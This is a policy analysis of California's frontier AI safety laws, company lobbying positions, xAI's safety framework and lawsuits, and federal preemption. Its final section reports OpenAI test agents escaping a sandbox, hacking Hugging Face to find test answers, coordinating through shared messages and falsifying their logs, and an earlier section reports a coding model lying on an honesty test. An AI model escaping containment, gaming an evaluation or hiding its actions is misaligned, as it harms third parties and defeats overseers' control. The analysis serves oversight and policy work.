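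The endorsement was about as hedged as Anthropic's letter from the week before, in which Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. But Musk was clearer about what California should do, because Amodei never asked Newsom to sign. Anthropic's letter is still much better evidence of a company's position, because Amodei wrote it on the company's behalf and assessed particular provisions. Musk wrote in the first person and did not mention xAI.

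xAI had a more direct connection to the bill through Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company and directed the Center for AI Safety. The center's Action Fund was one of SB 1047's sponsors. Musk therefore had access to an adviser who knew the bill well and wanted it to pass. This doesn't show that Hendrycks persuaded him, and an outside adviser's views are not company policy.

### Worry about AI, or a cost for rivals?

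The simplest explanation for the post is that Musk meant it. The Future of Life Institute traces his warnings to 2014, when he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and asked for regulatory oversight. In 2023 he told senators there was some chance AI would kill everyone, and in 2024 he put the chance of AI going bad at 10 to 20 percent. The 2014 warning is the most useful evidence because he made it nine years before he founded xAI, when he had no AI model company to protect, though it goes back only half of the 20 years he claimed.

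A more cynical explanation is that Musk endorsed SB 1047 because its audits and lawsuits would have slowed down the companies xAI was trying to catch. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI.

The bill made no exception for late starters, which weakens this explanation. *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024) pointed out that xAI would itself be subject to the requirements, even though Musk had pledged to leave California. xAI was also about to build models of the size the bill targeted. It later said that it began training both Grok 3 and Grok 4 in about September 2024, within weeks of the post. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, had passed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used the same threshold,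 so xAI would probably have been one of the first companies it affected. An annual audit also takes a larger share of a young company's budget than of Google's.

Musk's worry about AI explains his post better than commercial interest does, though it makes xAI's conduct the following year harder to understand. Direct evidence of the worry dates from long before 2024, whereas the commercial explanation rests on what he stood to gain. The bill could have hurt his rivals more than it hurt him, and he gave up nothing by posting on X.

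### No stated position on SB 53

xAI does not appear among SB 53's supporters or opponents in the Assembly committee's September 2025 register, although the bill required less of the company than SB 1047 would have and Musk had said he wanted regulation. Soon after Newsom signed SB 53, the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) recorded "no public stance" from xAI on the bill, New York's RAISE Act, or whether federal law should override state AI laws.

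The institute also gave OpenAI the label "no public stance" on SB 53, and filed OpenAI's letter asking Newsom for a safe harbour under a separate heading. A company with this label may therefore still have tried to change how the law would apply to it. The institute lists no such letter from xAI under any heading, and names no trade association that spoke for xAI in the way TechNet spoke for Google.

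The 2026 index repeats the entry and adds that xAI took no public stance on Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the index does not cover any xAI response to the Hugging Face hack in July or to OpenAI's request in August.

### The safety framework

xAI had a written safety framework before SB 53 required one, and had trouble keeping to it. It had promised at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish a framework. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's first draft, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came in August, six months late.

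The August version set a limit on dishonesty, measured with a test called MASK. Testers ask a model a question neutrally, then ask again while pressing it to lie, and compare the answers. xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time, which is a lenient limit. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test.

xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks companies' safety promises, replied that a model acting as an agent is if anything a greater risk for loss of control. Her argument is the stronger one if MASK measures what xAI used it for. A coding agent that misreports its own work can do more damage than a chatbot that tells a lie in conversation, and its user may have a harder time noticing.

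SB 53 was not yet in force, so xAI risked only embarrassment. The Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to $1 million for the same conduct from January 2026 onward.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated two days before the law took effect, was the company's answer to SB 53, and in it xAI declared that it complied with the act. It kept two numerical limits from the August version: the one on MASK, and a rule that xAI's models answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But xAI also wrote that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark, depending on the "modality and/or type of release". The company could have used that sentence to defend another coding model that failed the test.

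Six months later xAI issued a new version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). It covers more kinds of risk than the December text but is much less precise.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules it refers to | SB 53 | Safety and Security chapter of the EU code |
| Main risks | Malicious use; loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
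| Named tests | Six, including MASK | None |
| Numerical limits | Two | None |
| Help for cyberattackers | xAI's models remain below a human professional | Frontier models working as agents can give attackers meaningful help |
| Condition for release | Benefits may outweigh the risk on one benchmark | xAI must judge the risks acceptable |
| Telling the authorities | xAI "may" do so if it thinks this warranted | xAI will file the incident reports the law requires |
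| Attackers considered in security | Motivated non-state actors | State-sponsored actors and insiders as well |

Several of these changes are improvements. The December wording made it optional to warn the authorities of an imminent threat, although SB 53 requires it when lives are at risk. xAI also took cyberattacks more seriously in June than it had in December.

Removing the numbers matters more for enforcement. SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own framework, and an outsider could have quickly compared a MASK score with the December limit. The June text refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" without specifying any, so the state would have to show that xAI had not really found the risks acceptable. It is also doubtful that the June text meets SB 53's requirement to describe xAI's danger thresholds.

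xAI probably had Europe in mind when it made the revision. In 2025 it had signed only the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code, leaving out the chapters on transparency and copyright, and the June text follows that chapter closely. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the whole code.

The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts gave xAI's framework a D, the lowest mark among the five companies that had published a framework. The panel credited xAI with "some useful threat modeling" but judged its thresholds "effectively non-binding". It also found no one with defined authority over decisions and no advisory, audit or oversight body. xAI's overall mark fell from D to F between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the institute's assessment.

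One panel member, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. xAI was the only one of the five companies that did not return the institute's survey, so reviewers knew less about its internal arrangements. Still, readers can easily check the panel's main criticism against the December text, in which xAI assigned "risk owners" to monitor dangers but did not say who could stop a release. The panel finished gathering evidence before the June revision, so it did not grade that version.

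### The lawsuit over training data

On 29 December 2025, the day before the date on its SB 53 framework, xAI sued California over AB 2013, a different disclosure law. AB 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

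xAI makes three arguments:

- California is compelling it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment.
- Forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property.
- The law is too vague for a company to know what it must publish.

California answers that it wants only general descriptions, which help people compare products, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

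xAI published a summary anyway, in the same file as its December framework. It named four broad sources: public internet data, data from third parties, data from users or contractors, and data it generated itself. It gave the size of its datasets as "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens". A competitor could learn almost nothing from this. If California accepts so general a summary, the law threatens few secrets. If it demands more, xAI's complaint about vagueness becomes stronger, because the statute lists twelve topics without fixing how much detail each needs. At the appeal hearing Judge Danielle Forrest pressed the state's lawyer on this point, asking where its power to demand information would end.

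In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry and had not shown that it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

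The appeal could affect SB 53 too, although xAI has not challenged that act in this case. SB 53 also requires companies to publish documents, so the effect depends largely on how strict a test the judges apply to compelled disclosure. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling reason and a closely tailored rule. Bernal applied an intermediate test, and California wants a more lenient one. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could undermine SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Even the intermediate test would give companies better grounds to sue.

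SB 53 would be easier to defend than AB 2013. It lets companies redact trade secrets, which weakens the argument about property, and preventing mass deaths is a stronger reason for disclosure than helping customers choose a chatbot. Transformer interviewed two opponents of the lawsuit, Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Both expected xAI to lose, even though they were trying to rally support against the suit and had reason to exaggerate the danger.

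xAI has also gone to court against other states. It sued over Colorado's AI act in April 2026, in what Miller (2026), in *Musk's legal fight against US state AI laws grows*, described as a campaign to stop states from regulating AI. In July it challenged a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of people, according to ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026). These laws deal with different problems from SB 1047, and a person can want rules against catastrophe while opposing rules on training data or images. But xAI has put far more effort in public into fighting state AI laws than into supporting one.

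The Ninth Circuit heard the California case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. The court is deciding only whether to suspend AB 2013 for now. The trial court has paused its proceedings until the appeal is over, and xAI must obey the law in the meantime.

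## Should California or Congress regulate frontier AI?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all said they would rather follow one federal law on frontier AI than a different law in each state. They disagree about what a state should do while Congress has passed nothing.

### Wait for Congress, or legislate now and yield later

In 2024 OpenAI wanted California to leave frontier AI safety to Congress, even though Congress was not close to passing a law on it. The position had no time limit, so California would keep waiting under it however long Congress failed to act.

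Anthropic thought a state should legislate first and give way to federal regulation later. Amodei told Newsom in August 2024 that catastrophic risks "might be best handled at the federal level" in theory, but Anthropic was concerned that Congress would not act in time.

Congress can override state AI laws, but a state can also specify in its own statute when it will defer to federal rules. SB 53 does this only for incident reporting. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a similar law, SB 315. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer can comply with the state's law by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated. That standard must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and its rules on incident reporting and independent audits must be substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. The standard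 doesn't have to require any reports to Illinois.

Illinois is therefore willing to give up more than California, but only in exchange for a federal law that does more. This matters for judging the companies because a company could describe a federal law as a national approach whether it replaced state duties with national ones or just cancelled them.

### The case for leaving it to Congress

Events since 2024 have strengthened OpenAI's argument that the federal government has the relevant expertise. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes what followed Anthropic's restricted release in April 2026 of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CAISI, the federal testing centre, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release,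 an arrangement it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June the federal government used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. California cannot impose export controls and has no intelligence agencies to tell it which capabilities would help an enemy.

California can compel developers to disclose information but has fewer experts than CAISI, which still cannot require developers to cooperate. Amodei suggested in 2024 that the state could use the guidance federal testers publish. That would help, but it would not give California the knowledge the federal government keeps secret.

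There is also a democratic argument for a single federal standard. A developer usually trains one model and releases it nationwide, so the strictest large state may end up setting the rules for everyone. People in Ohio help elect Congress but not California's legislature.

OpenAI compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which it said the federal government primarily regulates. But state commissions regulated local telephone service for decades alongside a federal agency with binding powers. The comparison supports creating a federal AI regulator more than it supports keeping states out until one exists.

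Some members of Congress also wanted California to hold back. Lofgren wrote to Wiener opposing SB 1047 on 7 August 2024. Eight days later, she and seven other California Democrats in the House warned of unintended consequences for innovation and urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. OpenAI called this a "rare step". Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill.

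The eight House Democrats' opposition mattered politically because they came from Newsom's own party and state. It is weaker evidence that California should wait for Congress, since most of the objections Wiener answered in his reply to Lofgren were about the bill's contents. She thought it focused on hypothetical dangers, relied on standards that did not exist and would drive companies away. A federal law with the same contents would face the first two objections too. The eight also couldn't promise a federal alternative, because Republicans controlled the House.

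### Congress's record

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that Congress had passed no major technology legislation except the TikTok ban "since computers used floppy disks to share data". He said Congress had not legislated on data privacy, the harms of social media or net neutrality, and that California had stepped in on all three. He also argued that legislators who wait for safety standards to become completely clear will never pass anything.

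The line about floppy disks is an exaggeration. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022 to subsidise semiconductor factories. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Congress can evidently pass technology laws that offer money or address a narrow harm almost everyone condemns. But Wiener was right about safety laws for frontier models. Congress has not passed one in the more than two years since his letter.

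Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but agreed with Wiener on this question, writing that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. A state also risks less by legislating first than by waiting. If it legislates and Congress then acts, companies will have spent money on rules that applied for a few years. If it waits and Congress never acts, there will be no binding rules when something goes wrong. This argument is less persuasive for a harsh law, which could lead companies to withhold models before Congress had time to override it. It works best for a law like SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish and report information.

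State laws can also serve as models for Congress. CSIS found that the core elements of the state bills were already inspiring a possible federal bill. Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect California's experience to provide evidence for federal policy. One of their co-authors, Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

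### What the companies asked of Washington

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, which gave the companies a chance to request the federal rules they said they preferred.

In its March submission, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state rules, including rules on the security of frontier models. Google, in its submission that month, also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, whose regulation it considered a federal matter. Anthropic asked the federal government to build its capacity to test models for national security risks, but did not ask it to override state laws.

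OpenAI proposed a bargain in which voluntary federal arrangements would replace binding state rules. Five months later, it proposed much the same exchange to Newsom in the form of a safe harbour.

In May the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The bill didn't replace those laws with federal safety rules for frontier models, so companies' positions on it distinguished those that wanted federal regulation from those that mainly wanted less state regulation.

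Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. In a New York Times essay in June, Amodei called it too blunt and proposed a national transparency standard instead, which could supersede state laws. The Financial Times reported the same month that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Altman had told a Senate committee in May that OpenAI would find it very difficult to comply with 50 sets of rules, and that he favoured one light-touch federal framework. Supporters of the moratorium made the same complaint about state rules, but the moratorium did not include the framework Altman wanted.

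On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The table covers the federal questions on which the companies' positions are clearest.

| Federal question | Supported | Opposed | Other positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding state laws on frontier models, March 2025 | OpenAI, Google | – | Anthropic asked for federal testing, not preemption |
| Ten-year moratorium, mid-2025 | Google and Meta, through lobbyists | Anthropic | OpenAI wanted one light-touch federal framework; xAI took no public stance on preemption |
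| Voluntary federal testing before release, by June 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI | – | – |

Companies' positions on the December 2025 executive order and the 2026 federal bills are harder to score, because a company that news reports don't mention may still have lobbied on these measures.

Anthropic's record is the most consistent, but its proposal for a national standard was weak. In 2025 it published a transparency framework that it thought could apply at the federal, state or international level. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, and counted Anthropic's as one of the two lightest. Anthropic's was also the only one without security measures, which CSIS found surprising. If Congress had enacted that framework and overridden state law, Californians would have lost SB 53's requirement that companies describe how they protect unreleased models from theft.

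### Federal action after the moratorium

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. According to CSIS, it created a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. The order could not repeal a state law by itself, since the task force would still have to persuade a judge. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act about a week later, according to Davis Polk. In August 2026, KPMG wrote in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the administration would challenge the California, New York or Illinois law.

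In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light national framework that would override state AI laws it considered cumbersome. After Mythos, the administration briefly considered requiring a government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". The order that Trump signed in June made the review voluntary, so it would not meet Illinois's conditions for deferring to federal rules.

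Members of Congress produced stricter proposals. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Unlike the moratorium, the draft, called the Great American AI Act, would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates still opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

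In July, Obernolte and Trahan offered a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers' duties under the bill would vary with their size and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. These duties are closer to those in the Illinois law than to those in SB 53, which does not require audits.

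Senators discussed going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks in September among John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws, given developers a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

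These were two of the most contested features of SB 1047. The Senate draft arguably went further, because it let the government decide first whether a release was safe, and the company would have to sue to overturn that decision. SB 1047 left the decision to developers unless the Attorney General went to court.

### How different the state laws are

Companies arguing for federal rules often warn of a "patchwork" of many state laws that conflict or duplicate one another. The hundreds of AI bills they cite as evidence cover subjects ranging from chatbots to hiring. Only California, New York and Illinois have passed comprehensive safety laws for frontier models. The table compares the three laws as enacted and draws mainly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

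| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with heavier duties | Over $500 million in group revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
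| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Registration with the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |

The laws are so similar because New York and Illinois copied California. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment noted that the leading state bills after SB 1047 already overlapped, with more emphasis on transparency and less on liability. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended RAISE Act still differs from SB 53 in a few important ways.

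Lawyers still disagree about whether state frontier AI laws form a patchwork. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote that Illinois had added to an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the three states had in effect created a national standard.

The second description fits the laws better for now. They differ in how much they require, but a company can comply with all of them. It can publish a single framework and meet all three deadlines by reporting every incident within 72 hours. It will also have to register in two states, send some documents to three agencies, and hire an auditor for Illinois. Latham & Watkins expected existing compliance programmes to need "only modest adjustments" apart from the audit.

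Companies have more reason to worry about future state rules than current ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which may diverge from California's. Michigan and Massachusetts are considering their own bills, and Newsom has proposed emergency powers that no other state has. The patchwork argument is therefore strongest as a prediction, since companies can manage three similar laws but might not be able to manage a dozen that diverge every year.

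Uniformity also has a drawback, because states that copy a law copy its mistakes. The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's, so Illinois probably would not have required a report of the Hugging Face hack either. If Congress had copied the same wording in 2025 and barred states from adding to it, only Congress could have fixed the gap.

Companies have also influenced the state laws they might later ask Congress to replace. The Daily Herald reported that amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic and others. The amendments clarified who could carry out an audit, what it should cover and how auditors would protect proprietary information. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the bill, which supports the idea that a company can accept a state law it has helped to shape. At the signing, Illinois governor JB Pritzker said Congress and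 the president should pass similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests".

### Where things stand in December 2026

Congress still has not passed a frontier AI safety law. Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. The FRONTIER Act and any other bills the current Congress does not finish will expire in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

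OpenAI now wants states to pass matching laws that Congress can later turn into a national law, and to leave national security to the federal government. Anthropic is still asking California for more regulation, including giving courts the power to block dangerous AI programs. The clearest evidence of Google's and Meta's positions is from 2025, when Google asked for federal preemption and lobbyists for both companies backed the moratorium on state AI laws. xAI is challenging several state AI laws in court but has agreed to let federal experts test its models.

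A company could show that it sincerely prefers federal law by endorsing a specific federal bill with duties at least as strong as the state duties it would preempt. The conditions under which Illinois's law yields to federal law are a convenient benchmark, since OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that law. The company would also have to oppose preemption that doesn't replace state duties with federal ones, as Anthropic did in 2025, and make sure that its trade associations were not lobbying against these positions.

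Evidence from September 2026 suggests otherwise for at least part of the industry. WilmerHale reported that top AI executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favoured self-regulation over government oversight. If a company supports this approach and also tells California to leave frontier safety to Congress, it is asking both governments not to impose binding rules.

The Senate proposal would be a harder test of the companies' positions, particularly OpenAI's. In 2024 OpenAI objected to California enforcing SB 1047 but did not criticise the duty of care or the ban on unsafe releases. If its objection was about which government should act, it has little reason to resist similar rules from Congress. Google and Meta could oppose the Senate proposal more consistently, because they objected to SB 1047's requirements as well as to California enforcing them.

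## Rules before harm, liability after it, or disclosure only?

Apart from which government should regulate AI, companies and legislators disagreed about when a state should act against a developer and on what grounds. They argued over three designs:

- The state requires adequate safeguards and can take a developer to court for lacking them, even if nothing has gone wrong. Wiener built SB 1047 around this power.
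- The developer chooses its own precautions, and pays if they were inadequate and contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic proposed this in 2024.
- The developer publishes a safety plan, and the state punishes it for lying about the plan or breaking it. SB 53 works this way.

Neither bill used only one of these designs. SB 1047 also required companies to publish plans, and SB 53 leaves victims free to sue for negligence. But the designs give a company different reasons to write a good plan, and a hypothetical company makes the differences easier to see.

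### A weak plan before and after an accident

Alder has $2 billion in yearly revenue and spent $200 million on computing to train its newest model. Its safety plan is honest but weak. Alder tests the model's hacking ability once, shortly before release, and nobody monitors what the model does in earlier internal tests. During one of those tests, the model gets onto the internet and does $600 million of damage to other companies' systems but injures no one.

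The table shows what the law could do to Alder, and what it could do if Alder had instead published a strong plan and secretly ignored it.

| | Required safeguards (SB 1047) | Liability only | Disclosure (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak plan, before the accident | A court can order better safeguards; no fine unless the danger is imminent | Nothing | Nothing |
| Weak plan, after the accident | Fine of up to $20 million, plus damages | Alder pays some or all of the $600 million | No fine for the plan |
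| Strong plan ignored, before the accident | A court can order Alder to follow it | Nothing | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| Strong plan ignored, after the accident | Fine of up to $20 million, plus damages | Alder pays, and its broken promise helps the victims' case | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |

Suppose monitoring would cost Alder $10 million a year and cut the yearly chance of the accident from 5 percent to 1 percent, reducing the expected damage by $24 million a year. If Alder knew it would have to pay for all the damage, monitoring would save it money. But if victims could prove their case only one time in three, monitoring would reduce Alder's expected payments by just $8 million a year, and Alder would save money by skipping it. How well liability prevents harm therefore depends heavily on whether courts can trace the harm to a developer and judge its precautions.

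The fine in SB 1047 would have added little to this calculation, since cutting the chance of a $20 million fine by four percentage points is worth $0.8 million a year. The bill would have put more pressure on Alder by also letting the Attorney General seek injunctions and monetary and punitive damages. An injunction doesn't depend on Alder's estimate of its own risk, so it could work on a company that was reckless or wrong about its risk.

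The state would still have to find the weakness and persuade a judge that reasonable care required monitoring. If Alder's rivals also skipped monitoring, their plans would help Alder's defence, because the bill told courts to compare developers. In 2024, Anthropic worried about the opposite mistake, that officials would force a company to adopt precautions that don't work.

Disclosure requires the least expertise from the state, because officials only have to compare what a company did with what it wrote. But it also gives Alder a reason to promise less, because each specific commitment is another one the state can penalise it for breaking. xAI's removal of its numerical limits in June 2026 reduced its risk of a fine in this way, whatever the company's reason.

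Alder would still have to publish its weak plan, so customers, journalists and legislators could notice that it did no monitoring. After an accident, victims could use the plan in a negligence case. The Legislature acknowledged that publication may not be enough. Its findings in SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the act's operative sections don't require that care.

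### Safety frameworks in SB 53's first year

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect. The law required the companies to follow these frameworks but let them decide what to promise.

Companies have since weakened some of their most demanding promises. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if they approached certain red lines. SB 53 permits this, and nobody has to accept the justification a company publishes for the change.

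Companies need some freedom to revise their frameworks, since a threshold chosen in 2024 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But the law treats a company that replaces a promised pause with a better safeguard the same as one that drops the pause because a rival is catching up. It fines a company only for breaking a promise still in force, so the safest way for a company nearing a threshold to avoid a fine is to edit its framework first.

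Outsiders can't easily tell how well companies are following their frameworks. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, privacy committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Companies can redact the documents they publish, and they send their summaries of risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services confidentially. The office's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027.

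Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not give the Attorney General the right to see a company's unredacted plan on request. He can still subpoena documents in an investigation, but only if he already suspects wrongdoing.

Employees could supply that suspicion. Winshell's (2025) investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. The gap is smaller than the title suggests, because existing California law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law, including a violation of SB 53's disclosure rules (AI Safety Newsletter, *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*). Employees outside the safety teams have less protection if they report a danger that breaks no law, such as a weak framework that the company is following exactly.

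### The alleged breach over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the company's first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

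OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had found no long-range autonomy in the model, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts.

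The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove this, since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had said that it lacked a definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Encode's Nathan Calvin read the documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

OpenAI's position would be stronger if it had amended the framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. A note in a model's safety report is weaker because it lets the company decide what a promise means when keeping it becomes inconvenient.

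Whether OpenAI broke the law may depend on which part of SB 53 the state uses. The act excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. OpenAI could therefore have broken the law even if it sincerely misread its own framework, unless a court resolved the ambiguity in its favour. If courts do that routinely, companies will have another reason to write vague frameworks.

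Nolan wrote that OpenAI could face millions of dollars in fines, but the cap is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to show several violations to reach that amount. The Attorney General's office told her that it was committed to enforcing the law and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Disclosure allowed the Midas Project to make a specific, checkable accusation, because OpenAI had to publish its framework and its risk assessment. But only the Attorney General can seek a fine, and because he did not comment, the companies had no official interpretation of what following a framework requires.

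### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and ran them in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The models found a way out. According to OpenAI, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke into its systems to look for them.

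OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one more capable model that it had not released. Many copies were running at once as separate agents. According to Mission Local, outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents discovered a place where other agents were leaving messages and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents falsified parts of their activity logs.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role days later. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. It said publicly that the incident showed a need for stronger protections during evaluations and better monitoring of internal tests.

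Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from a late August report by the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI voluntarily gave them access and set the limits of their work. They examined activity from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI said it had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and repaired the failure, both of which a state investigator would have wanted to ask about.

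Anthropic and Meta disclosed unauthorised access by their own agents within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not made public. Voluntary disclosure thus revealed several incidents but missed at least one. It also gives little information about companies that have disclosed nothing, because they may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or kept quiet.

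### Which text would have required a report?

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered it. The two bills define reportable incidents differently, and SB 53's definition changed between July 2025 and the final text.

#### SB 1047

Under SB 1047's two-part test, an incident had to involve one of four things, such as a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" or a critical failure of technical controls. It also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as a model causing $500 million of damage through conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill made no exception for incidents during testing.

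The hack meets the first part because OpenAI had asked its models to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company, and the controls meant to contain the models had failed.

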